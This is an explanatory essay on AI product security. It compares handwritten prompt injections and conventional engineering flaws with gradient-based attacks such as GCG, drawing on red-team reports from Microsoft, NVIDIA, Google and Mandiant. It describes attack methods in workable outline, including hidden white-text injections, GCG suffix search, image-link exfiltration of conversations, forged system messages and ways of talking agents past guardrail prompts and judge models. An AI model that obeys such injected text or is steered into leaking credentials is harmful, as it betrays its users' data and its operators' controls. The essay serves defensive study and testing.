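# Why simple, low-cost attacks account for most real breaches of AI products

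## Three ways to attack an AI product

AI products are software systems built around a trained model, such as chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. People who test these products professionally often believe that attackers mostly succeed by simple, low-cost means, such as sending a well-worded message or exploiting a permission that nobody set. Much of the academic literature on machine-learning security concerns a different threat, in which an algorithm uses the model's mathematics to build an input that makes the model fail.

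The practitioners' view comes from several separate publications written years apart. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on a full-access review of deployed systems with millions of users. They judged that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than the ones researchers usually studied, and just as hard to defend against. The view's slogan is the title of a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's products with its permission to find weaknesses, made a version of the slogan one of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA's red team listed mostly familiar engineering mistakes in *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*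 (2025). At Google, Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. These publications are not fully independent, since Bullwinkel and colleagues take the slogan from Apruzzese and colleagues.

### One assistant, three attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads email, searches company documents and runs code. An employee can ask it to summarise the morning's messages, find a contract, or chart last quarter's sales. To make the chart, it writes and runs a short program. Red teams have tested real products with each of these abilities. The model inside the assistant is a trained network that only turns an input into an output. The product also includes the developer's standing instructions, a filter on incoming mail, an index of the documents,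 the accounts and tools the assistant uses, and the servers it runs on.

An outsider wants the assistant to forward an invoice to an address under their control. They download a freely available model, write the request in plain English, and run an algorithm that adjusts fragments of text around the request until the downloaded model obeys. The email they send contains a readable sentence between two runs of gibberish. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, built attacks of this form and planted them in the data of simulated assistants, including one that handled email, calendars and files. Their algorithm placed 15 tokens on each side of the instruction. (A token is the unit, a word or a piece of one, in which a language model handles text.)

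A second outsider skips the algorithm and writes an email by hand, ending it with a paragraph in white text on a white background. The employee can't see that paragraph, but the model receives it with the rest of the email, including its instruction to put a link to a malicious page in the summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues use nearly the same case to illustrate how they describe attacks. Fabian and Crisp describe white text aimed at an AI phishing filter, and point out that the sender loses nothing if the attempt fails.

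Both emails are indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in no special way but simply included in content the model reads, and which make it act against its user's wishes. Hofer and colleagues explain that the developer's rules, the employee's request and the email reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens, separated only by special markers. Nothing in the network's design forces it to treat the email only as data, and both attacks exploit this. They differ in how the attacker came up with the wording.

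The third attack requires no trick. An employee asks what the directors earn, and the assistant finds the file and answers. It can do so because the engineers who built the document index copied the files with an account that could read every folder, and did not carry over the folders' restrictions. Security staff would recognise this as a conventional flaw, since the model worked as intended and a search box with no AI would leak the same file. NVIDIA's red team often finds this flaw in products that search documents, including cases where the account used to copy the files had too much access.

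An attacker can also combine these methods. If the assistant runs whatever code the model writes without isolating it from the rest of the server, an attacker can take control of the server with a handwritten prompt injection. The injection gets the model to write malicious code, and the conventional flaw, running that code without isolation, gives it access to the server. NVIDIA's red team counts this among the most serious problems it keeps finding.

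### How a gradient guides an attack

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, giving the rate at which an output changes as that feature changes. Take the assistant's mail filter and suppose, far too simply, that it judges a message by two features on a scale from 0 to 1: how command-like the wording is (x₁), and how closely the vocabulary matches the employee's usual correspondence (x₂). It computes

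score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. An injection with x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.30 scores 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the filter blocks it.

The gradient of this score is (3, −2), so raising x₁ raises the score and raising x₂ lowers it. An attacker who wants a lower score therefore lowers x₁ slightly and raises x₂ slightly. Changing each by 0.05 gives the point (0.55, 0.35) and a score of 1.65 − 0.70 − 1 = −0.05, and the message passes. Steps of the same size in the other three combinations of directions give scores of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45, and the message is still blocked.

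With two features, anyone could find the right combination by trial, but the gradient becomes more useful as the number of features grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that if a linear classifier has n features whose weights have average size m, a step of size ε in the right direction in every feature shifts the score by ε × m × n. In the mail filter, that is 0.05 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.25. With a thousand features of the same average weight, a step of 0.0001 in each, too small to notice, would shift the score just as far. In their test, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent after a step of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

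A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so an attacker who takes several steps has to recompute it along the way. The computation runs backwards through the network's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, so the attacker needs to have them.

### The search for a suffix

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because a pixel can be made slightly darker but a token can only be swapped for a different token. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which combines gradients with trial and error. GCG was designed to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

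GCG leaves the forbidden request as it stands and adds a suffix. It then alters the suffix to make the model more likely to open its answer with a phrase of agreement. Zou and colleagues found that a model which begins in this way tends to continue with the forbidden content. The quantity that the algorithm tries to reduce, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening phrase. With a suffix of 20 tokens and the settings of the original comparison, a run goes like this:

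1. Use the gradient to estimate, at each position in the suffix, how much every possible replacement token would lower the loss. Keep the 256 most promising for each position.
2. Draw a random batch of 512 single-token swaps from this shortlist, and run the model on each to measure the true loss.
3. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat, 500 times in all.

The second step is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a jump, so the gradient's estimate may be wrong. The estimate still narrows the search. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and the shortlist holds 5,120 of them. Even so, a full run tests about 256,000 candidate suffixes.

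Zou and colleagues combined the gradients and losses from 25 requests and more than one model to get one suffix that worked for many requests. Hofer and colleagues later adapted the method to prompt injection by changing the target phrase. Their version searches for text that makes an assistant say it will carry out the attacker's task.

### What the attacker can see

The original form of GCG requires full access, meaning the model's weights and hardware large enough to run the model many thousands of times. The company in the example rents its model from a developer that keeps the weights private, so an attacker has only query access, which means sending inputs and observing outputs.

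How useful query access is depends on what the service returns. Some services return the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which an attacker can use to score inputs in a search that needs no gradient. Others return only text. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) places the interface to Anthropic's Claude models in this second group and describes a search that works with text alone. The program makes a random change to the input, asks the target model which of the two versions comes closer to a stated outcome, keeps that version and repeats. The average number of queries per attack ranged from 5 to 450, depending on the setting.

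An outsider who emails the company sees less than this. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible when the people who affect it cannot clearly see how it operates. The sender never reads the summary and may not learn whether the filter stopped the message, the model ignored it or the employee was away. They could practise on the bare model through an account with its developer, but without the company's own filter and instructions. Persistent querying also attracts attention. In *TrailBlazer* (2026), researchers tried to train an automated jailbreak method on GPT-5.2 and Gemini through the commercial interfaces, but account-restriction alerts prevented them from finishing.

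An attacker who can't access a model's weights can use a transfer attack. They optimise an input against a surrogate, a model whose weights they hold, and then use that input on the closed target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built suffixes on two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried several suffixes on each request. At least one succeeded for most requests on GPT-3.5 and about half on GPT-4, but for only about 2 per cent on Claude 2. They suggested that the attack worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, which made the surrogate resemble OpenAI's models.

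Researchers disagree about how much of a threat transfer attacks still pose. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats transfer as a major vulnerability, on the ground that attackers can optimise universal jailbreaks on strong open models and reuse them on closed ones. Hofer and colleagues found much weaker transfer with prompt injections. They took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on other models without further optimisation. The injections succeeded in roughly 22 to 36 per cent of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test with one small surrogate and one algorithm does not settle the question, and Zou and colleagues had improved transfer to some closed models by optimising against a wider mix of open ones. Still, the result suggests that an attacker without a model closely related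 to the target cannot count on transfer.

Closed services sometimes expose more than their owners intend. The owner of the company assistant might hide the probabilities in its answers but offer another function from which an attacker can work out a score. Researchers have shown that this is possible on a real service.

### Simple, cheap and gradient-free

Discussions of AI security tend to treat three properties of an attack as one. An attack is simple if a person without special training can devise it and carry it out. It is low-cost if the total burden on the attacker is low, counting time, skill, computing, queries and the risk of getting caught. It is gradient-free if no step computes a gradient. These properties are easy to confuse because some attacks, such as hiding instructions in an email as white text, have all three.

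Hofer and colleagues' experiments show that an attack can be gradient-free without being simple. In one, they kept the GCG procedure but chose candidate token swaps at random instead of using the gradient to shortlist them, and the altered version did about as well as the original. It still measures the loss on a large batch of candidates at every step, which takes a lot of computing and requires access to the model's probabilities.

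They also tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search in which one language model writes injections, a second scores the results, and the program develops the most promising versions further. TAP does not need gradients or weights. It took about 0.6 hours to produce an injection for a single task, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on one high-end processor. An injection meant to work across many tasks took an average of 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. However, TAP also made repeated calls to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and the running times do not reflect the cost of those calls.

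A gradient-based attack can also be cheap, particularly for someone who did not have to invent it. Zou and colleagues published their code for one such attack, GCG, in 2023. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that were given a library of more than 30 existing attack methods, including GCG, and wrote and tested new ones. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning parts of existing methods, and the resulting algorithms, which were also released, beat the earlier ones. Some attacks may need little computation as well. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports running GCG for 10 to 500 steps on a small open model and finding that minimal optimisation was enough for a suffix to carry over from one request to others. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026) sees the same fall in price across hacking generally, since AI has made custom attack tools cheap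 to produce.

Cheap computing does not give attackers access to a closed model's weights, however. The algorithms in *Claudini* also worked on models that the agents had not practised on, but running them against a new model still required that model's weights. Against a closed product, these algorithms therefore help only if a suffix optimised on another model also works on the product.

Simple attacks can still be risky or laborious. Typing a question about directors' pay takes seconds, but the person asking needs an employee's account, and the company's logs may include their name. Zhang and colleagues describe handcrafted attacks as often successful but labour-intensive, and Zou and colleagues gave saving that effort as one reason for automating the search.

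Even if no real attacker computed gradients, their attacks would not necessarily be cheap. An attacker might run a large, expensive automated search without computing gradients, or run a published gradient tool overnight for very little money.

### Findings, demonstrations and breaches

Reports of "attacks" on AI products contain different kinds of evidence, and the differences matter. A finding is a weakness that the owner's red team discovers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one in a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. A specially made file could cause the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders should never reach. The service's staff updated the component and isolated it from the network. The finding shows that the flaw existed and that skilled testers could find it, but not that a criminal had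 noticed it.

Outside researchers showed that Google's fine-tuning service could be used to optimise an attack on a closed model. The service let customers train Gemini models further on their own examples, and it reported a loss figure during training. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) set the learning rate so low that the model hardly changed. The loss figure then became a noisy measure of how close a candidate prompt injection was to working, and they used it to guide their search without seeing the model's weights. They told Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted the settings the method relied on. The researchers did not use the attack on anyone, and their work does not show whether real attackers would have made the effort.

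A breach occurs when an unauthorised party gains data, access or control. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. The leak only required copying a file, without any need to fool the model. Fabian and Crisp cite it as evidence that models are already being stolen.

Only actual breaches give direct evidence of their causes, and there are few to study. In March 2026, *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) still described the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real-world attacks on AI. Red-team findings help fill the gap, but they record what authorized testers chose to try. A team that looks first for ordinary weaknesses will report many of them, whether or not criminals also look there first.

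## What the red teams of Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google report

The red teams advise anyone who tests or defends an AI product to treat it as a whole system and begin with simple techniques. Microsoft's team argues for this most fully. NVIDIA's team gives much the same advice, based on flaws it keeps finding. Google's teams agree that ordinary security matters a great deal, but their publications don't compare handcrafted prompts with gradient-based attacks.

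### Microsoft's reasons for starting simple

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first the team mostly looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of models. Between 2021 and October 2024 it carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including both bare models and complete systems such as Microsoft's copilot assistants.

Bullwinkel and colleagues count both security failures, such as stolen data, and harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, as failures. The team has increasingly looked for harmful content over the years. When they write that simple techniques "break" AI systems, this can mean getting a chatbot to write something illegal, which is very different from getting into someone's files.

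Their second lesson is that an attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients, and they give three reasons. In their operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The model is usually one of many components, and the most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several of them. Gradient-based attacks also need a lot of computing power and normally require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide.

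Only a side-by-side test could establish the claim about how well simple techniques work, and the paper gives no success rates for either kind of attack. The point about access holds for products that run on closed models, but not for those that run on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Microsoft's own Phi models, which the team also tested. The point about components is a good reason to look beyond the model, but it does not favour handwritten prompts over optimised ones, since an attacker could use an optimised injection for one step and a conventional flaw for the next.

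Bullwinkel and colleagues give an example of a simple attack on a model alone, in this case a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. When the testers typed a request for content that could help with a crime, the model usually refused. When they sent a picture with malicious instructions written across it, the model often complied. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training. Perhaps the developers had trained the model to refuse typed requests more thoroughly than the same words in a picture. The testers found the weakness after trying a variety of techniques, and exploiting it required only an image editor. They do not report a gradient-based attack on the same model, so the case shows that such an attack was unnecessary there, but not whether it would have worked better.

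In another operation, testers extracted private user data from a complete product. They first used prompt injections in a low-resource language, one with little training text, to find out which internal Python functions the product had. They then planted instructions in content the product would read. These instructions led the model to write a script that ran those functions, and executing it let the testers extract the data.

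The testers wrote all the injections by hand. An algorithm such as GCG would have struggled with the first step because it needs a target output, and the testers did not yet know the names of the functions they were looking for. But someone still had to work out how the parts of the product fitted together.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple techniques and whole-system attacks because they think real adversaries are more likely to try them. They base this on work by Apruzzese and colleagues and on their own observation that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than optimised suffixes do. They describe gradient-based attacks as powerful but often impractical or unnecessary.

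The team also automates attacks with PyRIT, a free toolkit it built. These attacks include Crescendo, which moves a conversation towards a forbidden request in small steps, and TAP, the gradient-free search described earlier. In a 2024 talk at Microsoft's BlueHat India conference, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, the team gave an example in which PyRIT saved close to 160 hours of manual probing, although the component that scored the results often failed when testers were looking for harmful content. Microsoft's experience therefore supports doing without gradients much more strongly than doing without algorithms.

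### Conventional flaws, then agents

Lesson 7 in the same paper is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. The team's example of an existing risk is the video application described earlier, which used an outdated FFmpeg component. The component had a flaw called server-side request forgery, which let an outsider make the server send requests. Attackers value this flaw because internal systems often trust requests from the company's own servers.

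The testers scanned the services behind the application and then made a malicious m3u8 file, a type of playlist that normally lists the addresses of pieces of video. Such a file can direct the server to an address inside the company's network. They sent it to the service and checked the responses for details of internal resources, an attack that did not involve the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trace flaws like this to poor engineering practice, such as mishandled errors, unchecked inputs, weak encryption of traffic, and passwords or keys left in source code. They also cite outside researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, and the researchers could work out much of the text from the sequence of lengths. The fault was in how the services transmitted their answers, so changing the model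 would not have fixed it.

The new risks in Lesson 7 come mainly from indirect prompt injection, which the team used in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. They expect better defences to need both ordinary software that cleans up the model's input and training that teaches the model to rank some instructions above others. They also call for more research on models, though they advise testers not to bother with gradients.

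In the BlueHat talk, the team said traditional security failures were "still top billing", even though prompt injection got all the attention. One example was a set of credentials in Copilot's source code. The talk also described a simple jailbreak that could have led to the deletion of tables in a production database, because the owner had turned Copilot on for that database. The jailbreak was a model failure, and it mattered because of what the product allowed the model to do.

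Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of tests on deployed agents, products in which a model chooses and uses tools over many steps. Testers most consistently exploited failures in human approval, the step where a person is supposed to check an agent's action before it goes ahead. The most reliable way to attack an agent was to hide instructions in outside content. Testers often combined this with memory poisoning, which plants an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. It only has to succeed once, because the agent recalls the instruction in later sessions.

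Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the product worked, such as which tools it had. The testers could often find this out just by asking the product. A leaked system prompt is mostly an embarrassment in a plain chatbot, but in an agent it reveals what an attacker could misuse. An outsider can then plan an attack almost as well as someone who has seen the design.

None of these attacks required computing gradients, and some required very little skill. But they differ from conventional flaws like the one in FFmpeg because they depend on manipulating a model. They don't show that conventional flaws had become rarer. Microsoft was revising a list of the ways agents fail, and an outdated video library would not belong on it, however often the testers found one.

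### NVIDIA's recurring findings

The method NVIDIA described for its red team in June 2023 had one phase for conventional flaws and another for model flaws. The second phase covered the topics of academic research, including evasion (changing an input so that a model produces a wrong output) and extraction (copying a model by querying it). The team's scope initially included gradient-based attacks.

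A year later, NVIDIA's team was talking mostly about other problems. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) described problems the team had observed in deployed systems after helping to test dozens of them. He only briefly covered what he called the "real" machine-learning attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data or extracting its weights, because he considered them important but well covered elsewhere. His choice of topics doesn't show how often such attacks work. He also classed jailbreaking as not really a security issue, whereas Microsoft's team counts jailbreaks among its results.

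Many of the problems on Harang's list have the same cause. A plug-in takes a user's sentence, has the model translate it into something a computer can act on, and runs the result with the plug-in's own permissions. If the result is Python code, an attacker who can influence the model's input can run code on the server. If it is a database query, the attacker can read or change records, which is a form of SQL injection. If it is a web address, the attacker can carry out a server-side request forgery like the one Microsoft found in the video application. Developers have known for decades how to guard against each of these attacks when the hostile text comes straight from a user, but here it comes from the model, whose output they trusted.

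Harang also described a leak caused by a safety filter that blocked any mention of a secret project. When a user guessed the project's name, the assistant refused to answer instead of saying it had no information, as it did for wrong guesses. The refusal confirmed that the project existed. Harang recommended keeping documents about secret projects away from the model.

The most elaborate case in the talk was an attack on a data-analysis product with several defences. A filter checked that questions were on topic, the model wrote Python to answer them, and the product ran the code in a restricted form of Python meant to be safe. Kai Greshake, a member of the team, wrote a prompt injection in layers. The outer text got past the topic filter, and the text inside it controlled how the product prepared the request. The deeper layers contained an instruction to write malicious code, the code that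 escaped the restrictions, and finally a command for the server to run. The product made the attack easier by returning its intermediate results to the user, including the filter's, so an attacker could see how well each layer had worked.

That attack needed no gradients and hardly any computing power, but few people could have written it. The term "handcrafted" covers both a rude request typed by a student and a single message with which a specialist defeats several defences, and the red teams report many attacks of each kind.

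In October 2025 NVIDIA named its three most significant findings from dozens of applications. Two of them, running model-written code and indexing documents with the wrong permissions, appeared in the example of the company assistant. Developers often start by letting the model write a few lines of code to draw a chart, then let it write calculations and database queries without isolating the code any better. Permissions in the index can be wrong even when engineers copy them faithfully, because the originals may already be wrong or changes to them take time to reach the index.

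Document indexes are also vulnerable when outsiders can write to them. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the user's address can add text to what it searches. An attacker can aim an injection at one person and one subject, which NVIDIA warns makes detection extremely difficult. The vulnerability is also hard to fix, because an assistant that summarises the day's email has to read email from strangers.

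The remaining finding concerned active content, meaning links and images in an assistant's answer that a browser acts on. An attacker injects an instruction for the model to include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server, and the model appends an encoded copy of the user's conversation to that address. The user's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the conversation to the attacker's server, and the server logs the request. A link can send the same data, but only if the user clicks it.

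Security researcher Johann Rehberger published this method in mid-2023. More than two years later, NVIDIA's team was still finding products vulnerable to it, although developers can block the image version by allowing images only from approved sites. This is good evidence for the red teams' position, because attackers have little need for new methods while a published one still works.

### Agents and their guardrails

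NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers six months of tests on products ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the testers exploited an agent, they usually saw the same failures. The most common was that nobody had restricted who could use the agent. Several agents held individual employees' credentials and answered anyone on the internal network. In the earlier example, this would mean that the assistant had the finance director's password and took requests from the whole company.

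The other recurring failures were tools that let an agent run any command, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords or access keys stored as readable text where the agent could reach them. These failures make each other worse, because an attacker who can talk to the agent can get it to run a command that finds a key, then send the key out over the network and use it elsewhere.

The most common defence the testers met was a system prompt instruction to avoid dangerous behaviour. Some developers had added a second model to judge inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past both. Sometimes they presented a harmful request as legitimate work by someone with authority, or built up to it gradually, using the earlier conversation to make each new request look harmless. They also asked for ordinary developer tasks with a harmful side effect, such as installing a package that ran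 their code during installation. A judging model would struggle to block this last kind of request, because coding agents need to install packages to be useful.

NVIDIA explains these failures by noting that a guardrail built from a language model is as unreliable as any other language model. It therefore recommends deterministic controls as the first line of defence, enforced by ordinary software that the agent cannot bypass through persuasion.

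Some things slowed the testers down. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Where a product limited outgoing connections, the testers had to work entirely through the conversation and restart it when the agent began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still often get credentials by persuading the agent to display them in the chat. Newer models were also harder to manipulate. The team writes that testers can still subvert nearly all of them with enough time and expertise, which is more than a "simple" attack would require.

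The same team computes gradients when it studies models. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, it attacked PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. The testers used an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The unaltered image produced the answer "stop". Because the testers had full access to the model, they could read its raw score for each possible answer and use gradients to adjust the pixels to raise the score for "go" and lower the score for "stop".

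After four steps, "stop" still scored higher than "go", at 13.125 to 11.812. After eight, "stop" had fallen to 9.062 and "go" had risen to 13.250. After 20, the scores were 5.562 and 13.688. In a model of this type, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is e raised to the difference between their scores, so "stop" was about 3.7 times as likely as "go" at step 4, and "go" was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop" at step 20. The team could also make the model answer "eject", which a developer who had planned for two answers might not have considered.

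NVIDIA's team then tried to confine the changes to a small patch, like a sticker on a real traffic light. The patches were so sensitive to placement and lighting that the team thought they were unlikely to work in the physical world, though an attacker could make sturdier ones by simulating those variations during the search. NVIDIA recommends using altered images like these to train and test models. In its publications, it advises developers to secure the whole system and also takes an interest in the strongest attacks on the model, without asking developers to choose between the two.

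### What Google's teams say

Fabian and Crisp predicted mostly "run-of-the-mill" threats in their July 2023 report, where they also list adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) among the six attack types they consider most relevant and realistic for real adversaries. The other five are prompt attacks, training data extraction, model backdoors, training data poisoning and model theft.

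Fabian and Crisp illustrate adversarial examples with two invented cases. In the first, a website features photographs of people its model recognises as celebrities. The model is freely available, so an ordinary person uses its gradients to alter a photograph of themselves until the site features it. In the second, someone wants to upload forbidden pictures to a social network. The network's filter is private, so they alter the images using a surrogate model until one gets past the filter. Fabian and Crisp wrote that such attacks transfer "reasonably well" between models, though Hofer and colleagues later found weaker transfer for prompt injections. Fabian and Crisp rate the possible harm from negligible to critical, depending on what the model is used for.

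The report says that conventional controls, such as locking down systems and models, can significantly reduce the risk from many attacks, especially those that tamper with a model or its training data. It adds that prompt attacks might need several layers of defence, and that some attacks might have no simple fix. It also warns that attacks on AI quickly become complex, and advises red teams to bring in AI specialists. A reader could fairly cite the report in support of both ordinary security and research on adversarial examples.

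Google's red team still listed adversarial examples among its simulated attacks in March 2026. Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote then that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a company builds a model into a product and gives it the ability to act. They also wrote that many attacks, such as prompt injection, do not require a doctorate in computer science and mathematics, and that attacking the AI may be the easiest route in some cases and conventional exploits in others. That last comparison is the closest Google's red team comes to Microsoft's second lesson, but it covers only attacks on AI versus attacks on ordinary software, and the team does not rank the two.

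The August 2026 post by Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, is about criminals who use AI agents to attack organisations of every kind. He expects these agents to be very good at finding weak passwords, credentials left on disk and accounts with too many permissions, though he acknowledges that there is little concrete intelligence so far about what attackers are building. He does not discuss adversarial examples. The post supports the general case for fixing basic flaws, but it is not evidence about how AI products fail.

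Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, compared GCG, which uses gradients, with a search that needs the model's probabilities but no gradients. The search, described by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely. In preliminary tests, they found it more efficient than GCG at producing injections that worked across different prompts, so they stopped evaluating GCG. They give no figures for this. Both methods are optimised attacks, so the result is weak evidence about handwritten prompts. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections by hand, but switched to automation because manual work was too slow and covered too few of the possible attacks.

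### Mandiant's clients

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tests other companies' AI products. Its report on this work, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), provides the strongest support within Google for the whole-system position. Mandiant reports that the most pressing problems come mostly from gaps in governance and basic maintenance, and rarely from novel attacks specific to AI. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, repeated the point in *New Mandiant AI security report*.

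The leaders of one Mandiant client were worried about theft of their model and poisoning of its training data, and told their security staff to prepare for both. But the product sent its questions to another company's model over the internet, so the client had no model to steal and no training data to poison. Mandiant's consultants found a real weakness in a different product, whose developers had stored users' chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where someone with access to the user's computer could read or alter them. Mandiant is contrasting basic flaws with threats such as model theft. It does not mention gradient-based attacks here, and in the same report it calls prompt injection a premier method of attack.

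Several of its findings from 2025 combine a conventional flaw with a model. In one, testers changed a user ID in a request and saved a prompt in another person's profile. The product's agent then emailed that person's private data to the testers every time the person logged in. In another, a chatbot correctly neutralised hostile code in its normal replies, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the product loaded the original code into a browser running on the server, which gave them access to other cloud resources. More than one chatbot passed what a customer typed as an order number to a database without checking it, so the testers could retrieve other records.

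*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Mandiant tested before release. The testers found an exposed API endpoint, an address where one program can send requests to another. They used SQL injection there to take remote control of the database server, which alone would have been a serious failure in any banking software.

The testers also tampered with the conversation history. The chatbot relied heavily on this history, which the user's side of the application sent back to the server in a format that was easy to edit. The testers intercepted it and inserted false "system" messages, a type reserved for the developer's instructions. The model accepted the false history, ignored its real instructions and let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

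It is hard to say whether this second attack exploited the model or the software around it. The software trusted data that a user could edit, which is an old mistake, but the forged text did damage only because the model followed it. Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the history cryptographically, so that the server can detect changes, and dropping any system message that comes from the user's side. Training the model to resist hostile users might not have helped much, because the forged messages appeared to come from the developer.

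### Missing counts and chosen methods

These publications do not contain enough data to calculate what share of successful attacks used handcrafted prompts, conventional flaws or optimised inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues chart the types of product they tested and how many operations looked for security or content failures, but do not break down their successes by technique. NVIDIA ranks its findings without giving numbers. Microsoft's 2026 update gives frequencies only in words, such as "high" and "very high". Mandiant describes cases and trends.

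Red teams have limited time, and Microsoft's red team advises starting with simple techniques. This order can lead a team to undercount the products that complex attacks would have breached. Suppose a team tests 100 products with handwritten prompts, succeeds on 90, and tries a gradient-based attack only on the remaining ten. It will record 90 successes for handwritten prompts and at most ten for the gradient-based attack, even if the latter would have worked on all 100. This is a sensible way to find problems worth fixing. The results are good evidence that simple attacks are often enough, but they provide little evidence of how well other attacks would have worked.

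Selection may skew Google's findings in the opposite direction. Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* that Google continuously scans its systems for known flaws, partly so that its red teams can concentrate on novel and unusual attacks. A red team that works after such a scan will see fewer outdated libraries than one without it, regardless of what attackers might find at companies that don't scan.

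The findings also depend on which products each team tested. Harang warned that products with document search were over-represented in his talk because his team saw so many of them. Most of the agents in NVIDIA's 2026 tests were connected to a chat service. Mandiant sees companies that pay for an assessment, and these may be more careful than average or already suspect a problem.

Red teams also don't behave quite like criminals. Google's may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, its members may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they never touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. The findings therefore omit some of the cheapest methods open to a criminal, such as paying an employee for a password.

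Many of the weaknesses in these reports were found before they could cause a breach. NVIDIA's 2025 findings came from systems that were not yet in production, and Mandiant took over the bank chatbot's database server before the chatbot was released.

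## The argument from cost

Unlike a red team, which tests whether attacks work, a criminal also has to decide whether they are worth the trouble, which is another reason to expect simple attacks. An attacker who can get what they want with a short email has no reason to pay for days of computing. If most attackers reason this way, a company should rank threats by how likely they are and how much damage they would do, even when it knows that a more elaborate attack would beat its defences.

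Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who makes a similar argument. He said that engineering a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common was the expensive part of an adversarial example, not the optimisation. Plenty of other attacks already got past detection, so he asked why anyone should prioritise this one.

### An attacker's choice

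The figures in this example are invented. An outsider wants the company assistant from the earlier example to forward an invoice, which would earn them $10,000. A handcrafted injection costs $50 in time and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. An optimised one costs $6,000 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The expected gain from one attempt is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost:

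- handcrafted: 0.40 × $10,000 − $50 = $3,950
- optimised: 0.90 × $10,000 − $6,000 = $3,000

The attacker does better with the handcrafted injection, even though it fails more often than it works. The best choice is the method with the largest net gain, which is not always the cheapest. If the prize were above $11,900, the optimised attack would be the better single attempt, because raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points would be worth more than the extra $5,950 it costs.

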